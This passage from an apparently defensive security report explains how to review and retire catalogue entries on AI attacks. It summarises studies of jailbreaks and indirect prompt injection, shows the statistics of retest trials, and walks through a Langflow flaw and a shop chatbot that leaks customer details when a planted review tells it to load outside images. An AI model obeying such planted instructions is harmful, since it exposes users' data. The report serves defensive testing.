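The reviewers then make one of four decisions. They keep an entry that still describes a threat to systems in use. They revise it if the flaw is real but the versions, success rate or conditions have changed. They merge it with another entry if both describe the same flaw, and keep the old names so that searches still find it. They retire it if they have good evidence that nobody uses the affected system or that the attack can no longer do harm there. Not knowing whether an entry is still relevant is a reason to keep it and say what information is missing. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies calls for a similar judgement about relevance before a record exists, when there is less evidence.

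Every decision needs a date and a reason, and a retired entry should keep its identifier and text. Otherwise a later team can't tell whether its predecessors tested the attack on a new model or simply stopped tracking it. Retiring an entry is different from rejecting one that was never valid, and rejections are common enough to check for separately. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the status of CVE records 30 days after publication. Of the 16,255 records published in the first quarter of 2026, 1,081 (6.7 per cent) had been rejected by then.

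Their data are also useful for timing reviews. Among records published between mid-March and December 2025, 92 were in KEV by the thirtieth day, and CISA added another 40 over the next 180 days. A review after one month would have missed about 30 per cent of the listings made in the first seven months. A second review after seven months seems sensible, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or somebody reports an attack.

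### Published attacks on newer models

Retests from 2026 suggest that many published attacks weaken on newer models, but that an attack's age alone is a poor reason to retire it. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a single family.

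Some methods also did far worse than their inventors had reported, but safer models may explain only part of the drop. Many earlier evaluations counted an attack as successful if the model seemed willing to help, even when its answer had strayed from the harmful question. Huang and colleagues tested several published ways of judging success on 330 responses that people had labelled. Only 24 per cent of the responses that one of them counted as successes were real successes. The 330 responses excluded obvious refusals, so they were harder to judge than usual. Still, a reviewer who compares a new success rate with the figure in an old paper may conclude that the model is safer when the judging was only stricter. Reviewers can avoid this by running the old and new models and judging both the same way, if the old one is still available.

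*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised with known jailbreaks. The disguises raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the share rose by about 21 percentage points. If all eight models count equally in the average, the five larger ones must have averaged almost no change. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

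That could be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues point out that the models may have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak. If so, the same request in a less familiar style might get through.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports less reassuring results. It rebuilt 30 attacks from their published descriptions and tested them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on as many as eight. The three studies used different attacks, models and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be compared directly. They also don't show how well the attacks would work on models released since.

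An old attack can become more relevant as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted an attack because they couldn't follow a complicated prompt and produced something useless. A more capable successor might follow it. Maple and colleagues, however, found that the smaller models were more vulnerable, so size isn't a dependable guide. An entry should record why an attack failed, because a refusal and a failure to follow the prompt lead to different expectations for the next version.

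### Why some attacks persist

Some weaknesses persist because they come from a model's design or training, which is why RAND calls many of its classes of weakness only partly patchable. Developers also tend to reuse much of the previous model's data and many of its methods when they build a new one. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a tool for finding attacks automatically, reports that attacks found on earlier versions of a model family often worked on later ones with minimal changes. Its researchers noticed this in passing and didn't measure how often it happened.

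There is better evidence for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent. A model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a more capable model no longer has the problem.

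The organisers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while those that had beaten vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. A team with time for only a few retests should therefore start with attacks that worked on the most robust models.

### Attacks that fail until someone adapts them

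The easiest way to retest a finding is to send the published prompt again. If it works, the weakness persists, but a failure shows only that this particular prompt failed. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a prompt from a fixed set never changes in response to a defence, whereas a real attacker can read the reply and revise the next attempt.

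In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences were designed to keep a model focused on the user's request and away from instructions in outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

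The study assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power and doesn't measure how much effort each attack took. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop most people who copy a prompt from a forum, which is a reason to record the effort as well as the result. A catalogue could limit each retest to a fixed amount of effort, such as two days' work by someone who has read the defence's documentation, and publish that limit with the result. An entry that reads "no success after two days of adaptation" is much more informative than one that reads "no longer works".

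Small differences in the setup can also change the result of a replay. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that injections that had succeeded on one model worked on a second in 4 of 88 cases under one defence and 14 of 36 under another. In the paper's own replays, the test scenario included two short warnings to ignore instructions in the data. The old attacks succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time with these warnings and 25.4 per cent without them. A reviewer who didn't notice the warnings could easily have attributed the lower figure to the model.

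### How many trials a retest needs

A short calculation shows how little a few failed runs prove. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a retest produces no successes, the highest rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that would make such a run of failures only 5 per cent likely:

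upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all 50 trials of a retest, it could still work up to 5.8 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058). A retest of that size would miss an attack that works 1 per cent of the time about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Ruling out a 1 per cent success rate at the same confidence takes 299 trials, all of them failures (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up).

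| True success rate | Chance of no success in 50 trials | Consecutive failures needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failures, which gives 6 per cent for 50.

The more often an attacker can try, the lower the success rate the team needs to rule out. A jailbreak that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the shop's chatbot retrieves a planted review 2,000 times a month, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would expose about two customers a month, but a test of fifty trials would almost certainly miss it.

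The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the system doesn't change between them. Sending the same input 299 times with the model's randomness turned off is close to running a single trial. Varying the customer's question and the other retrieved documents makes the trials more informative. The vendor may update the model during testing, so the reviewer should finish quickly. The bound applies only to the text tested, so even 3,000 failures of one paragraph don't bound the success rate of a different paragraph that an attacker writes later.

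### Evidence that attackers use a flaw

Retests show what an attacker could do, but security teams usually turn to KEV, CISA's list of exploited flaws, to see what attackers have done. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) says that KEV began in November 2021 and that the company VulnCheck keeps a similar list.

KEV now includes a fair amount of AI software. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA had added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different companies' models. In November, CISA flagged one in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), AI agents had used the flaw to take full control of a machine before a fix was available.

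All of these are flaws in ordinary software around a model, so KEV still doesn't help with a private chatbot that follows instructions in hidden text. A listing also doesn't show when the attacks began or whether they continue. A listing supports keeping an entry more strongly than a missing listing supports retiring one.

Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* observes that the number of known exploited flaws has not risen along with the number of reported ones. Robert Hansen and Ray Carney made the same point at the CVE Program's July forum. But Truesec also says that the US government has dismissed a significant part of CISA's workforce, so the count could be flat partly because fewer people are looking.

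The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE record a daily score from 0 to 1, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of its inputs, including the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions and published exploit code. The score does not reflect how much damage an attack would do or a particular company's defences.

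Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS with CVSS, the standard severity score, on 38,368 flaws published from mid-March to December 2025. They selected the top 5 per cent by each score as it stood 30 days after publication. Within the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the flaws to KEV. The EPSS selection contained 16 of those and the CVSS selection 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 3 and 4 out of 11, which is too few to show that either score is better.

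EPSS therefore seems useful for choosing what to examine first, but not for deciding what to drop. A team that retired everything outside its top 5 per cent would have discarded 24 of the 40. Scores can also change quickly. One flaw went from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days, and CISA listed it less than two months later. The test used the fourth version of EPSS. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, whose team helped to create EPSS, announces a 23 per cent improvement in the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026. A change in a flaw's score across that date is weak evidence of a change in risk, because the model changed too.

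The system probably covers AI less well than its overall record suggests. It doesn't score anything without a CVE identifier, and it learns from data collected where sensors and detection rules already exist. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reports very low scores for equipment in power substations, which ordinary criminals have trouble making money from. A specialised AI library used by a few hospitals could score low for the same reason, though an attack on it would matter a great deal to those hospitals.

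Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision method that produces an action rather than a score. The user answers a short series of questions, including whether exploitation is absent, demonstrated in a public proof of concept, or active. The questions depend on the user's role, because a vendor has to decide whether to write a patch and an operator has to decide whether to install it.

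SSVC suits AI findings better in one respect, since a team can ask its questions about a flaw that has no CVE identifier. But someone has to answer those questions, and *FORGE* (2026) cites a study in which language models asked to do so consistently overestimated and agreed poorly with experts. Nearly every attack from a research paper also comes with a demonstration, so most would get the middle answer to the exploitation question, which limits how well that question separates AI findings.

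| Evidence | What it adds to a review | Main gap for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| KEV | Confirmation that attackers have used a flaw | Flaws without a CVE identifier |
| EPSS | An estimate of exploitation in the next 30 days | The same flaws, and targets that sensors rarely observe |
| SSVC | A way to turn evidence into a decision | Provides no evidence of its own |

### Attackers in papers and attackers in practice

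A published attack may also depend on a kind of attacker that is rare in practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six most studied kinds of attack with the way 271 practitioners used AI at work. All six could apply to real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders would rarely have.

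*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises other differences between researchers and practitioners. Researchers mostly study a model on its own, while companies run it as part of a larger system. Most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

These findings are a good reason to record what access each attack needs and check whether an attacker could get it, but a weaker reason to retire academic attacks. Full knowledge of a model was an unrealistic assumption for many private systems in 2023, but anyone who wants to attack a product built on a downloadable model can now download and study that model. Practitioners' worries aren't a reliable standard either because, according to the same summary, many of them don't know how often attacks on machine learning occur.

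Recent attacks suggest that both groups may have focused on slightly the wrong threats. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected login credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Like the ShadowRay attackers, they needed no evasion, poisoning or model theft.

### A patched flaw in Langflow

A more recent Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, shows why the four questions need separate answers. Most of the evidence is in CrowdSec's report *CVE-2026-33497* (31 August 2026). Without logging in, anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could read files on it, including the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens.

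Langflow, the affected system, is still in use, and its developers had released a new version six days earlier. The flaw affects versions before 1.7.1. The number of servers still running those versions is unknown, but an internet scan could provide an estimate.

The attack shouldn't work on current versions, because version 1.7.1 fixed it. The developers strengthened the same part of the program again in version 1.9.0, so the reviewers should test both 1.7.1 and the newest release in case the original fix was incomplete. Because this is ordinary software, one careful run on each should be enough, plus one on a version from before the fix to confirm that the test works.

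CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 internet addresses between 19 and 31 August. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims or attackers, because an attempt may fail and one attacker can use many addresses. CrowdSec's detection rule had been running only since 3 August, three weeks after a public scanning tool added a test for the flaw, so earlier attempts could have gone unnoticed. As of 27 August, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog listed six other Langflow flaws but not this one.

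*Do present defences change the outcome?* Upgrading stops new thefts of the key but doesn't stop an attacker who already has it, so CrowdSec advises users to replace the key after upgrading.

The better decision is to revise this entry: "31 August 2026. Revised. Fixed in 1.7.1, but attackers are probing for older versions. Servers upgraded without a new key may still be exposed. Next review is due by March 2027, or sooner if CISA lists the flaw." A reviewer who checked only for a patch would have retired the entry, and one who checked only KEV would have marked it as unexploited.

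### The kettle review a year later

Suppose the entry for the kettle review records a leak in 6 of 20 attempts on the shop's original chatbot, and reviewers return to the entry a year later.

The chatbot is still in use, but the vendor has withdrawn the original model and the shop has moved to its successor. The reviewers build a test copy that allows images from outside addresses, as the original did, and plant the old paragraph. The attack fails in all 20 attempts. If it still worked 30 per cent of the time, 20 straight failures would happen less than once in a thousand such tests, so something has almost certainly improved. But 20 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 13.9 per cent. The reviewers continue to 299 attempts without a success, which rules out a success rate of 1 per cent for that paragraph.

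One of them then spends a day rewriting the attack for the new model. She picks her most promising version and runs it 100 more times, not counting the trials she used to choose it, because those would inflate the success rate. The model leaks the test customer's details in 9 of those runs, so the attack does work on it.

Exploitation is confirmed in only one case, a customer's loss, and it is unknown whether there were others. The shop's logs show none, but they go back only 90 days. KEV and EPSS don't cover the chatbot because it has no CVE record.

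Next the reviewers restore the shop's real settings, which block outside images. The model follows the paragraph's instructions about as often as before, but nothing reaches the reviewers' server. They confirm the block by reading the configuration, which is stronger evidence than another hundred trials. They also notice that the chat window still shows ordinary links, which a customer might click.

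The reviewers split the entry because the chatbot's two vulnerabilities now have different outlooks. They also merge in a separate entry about the same hidden text in a supplier's manual.

| Entry | Decision on 5 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window loads images from any address | Retire | The shop blocks outside images; reopen if it allows them again |
| Chatbot obeys instructions in retrieved reviews | Revise | The original text failed 299 times, but an adapted one worked in 9 of 100 trials on the new model |
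| Chatbot obeys instructions in suppliers' manuals | Merge into the entry above | Same vulnerability, reached through a different document |
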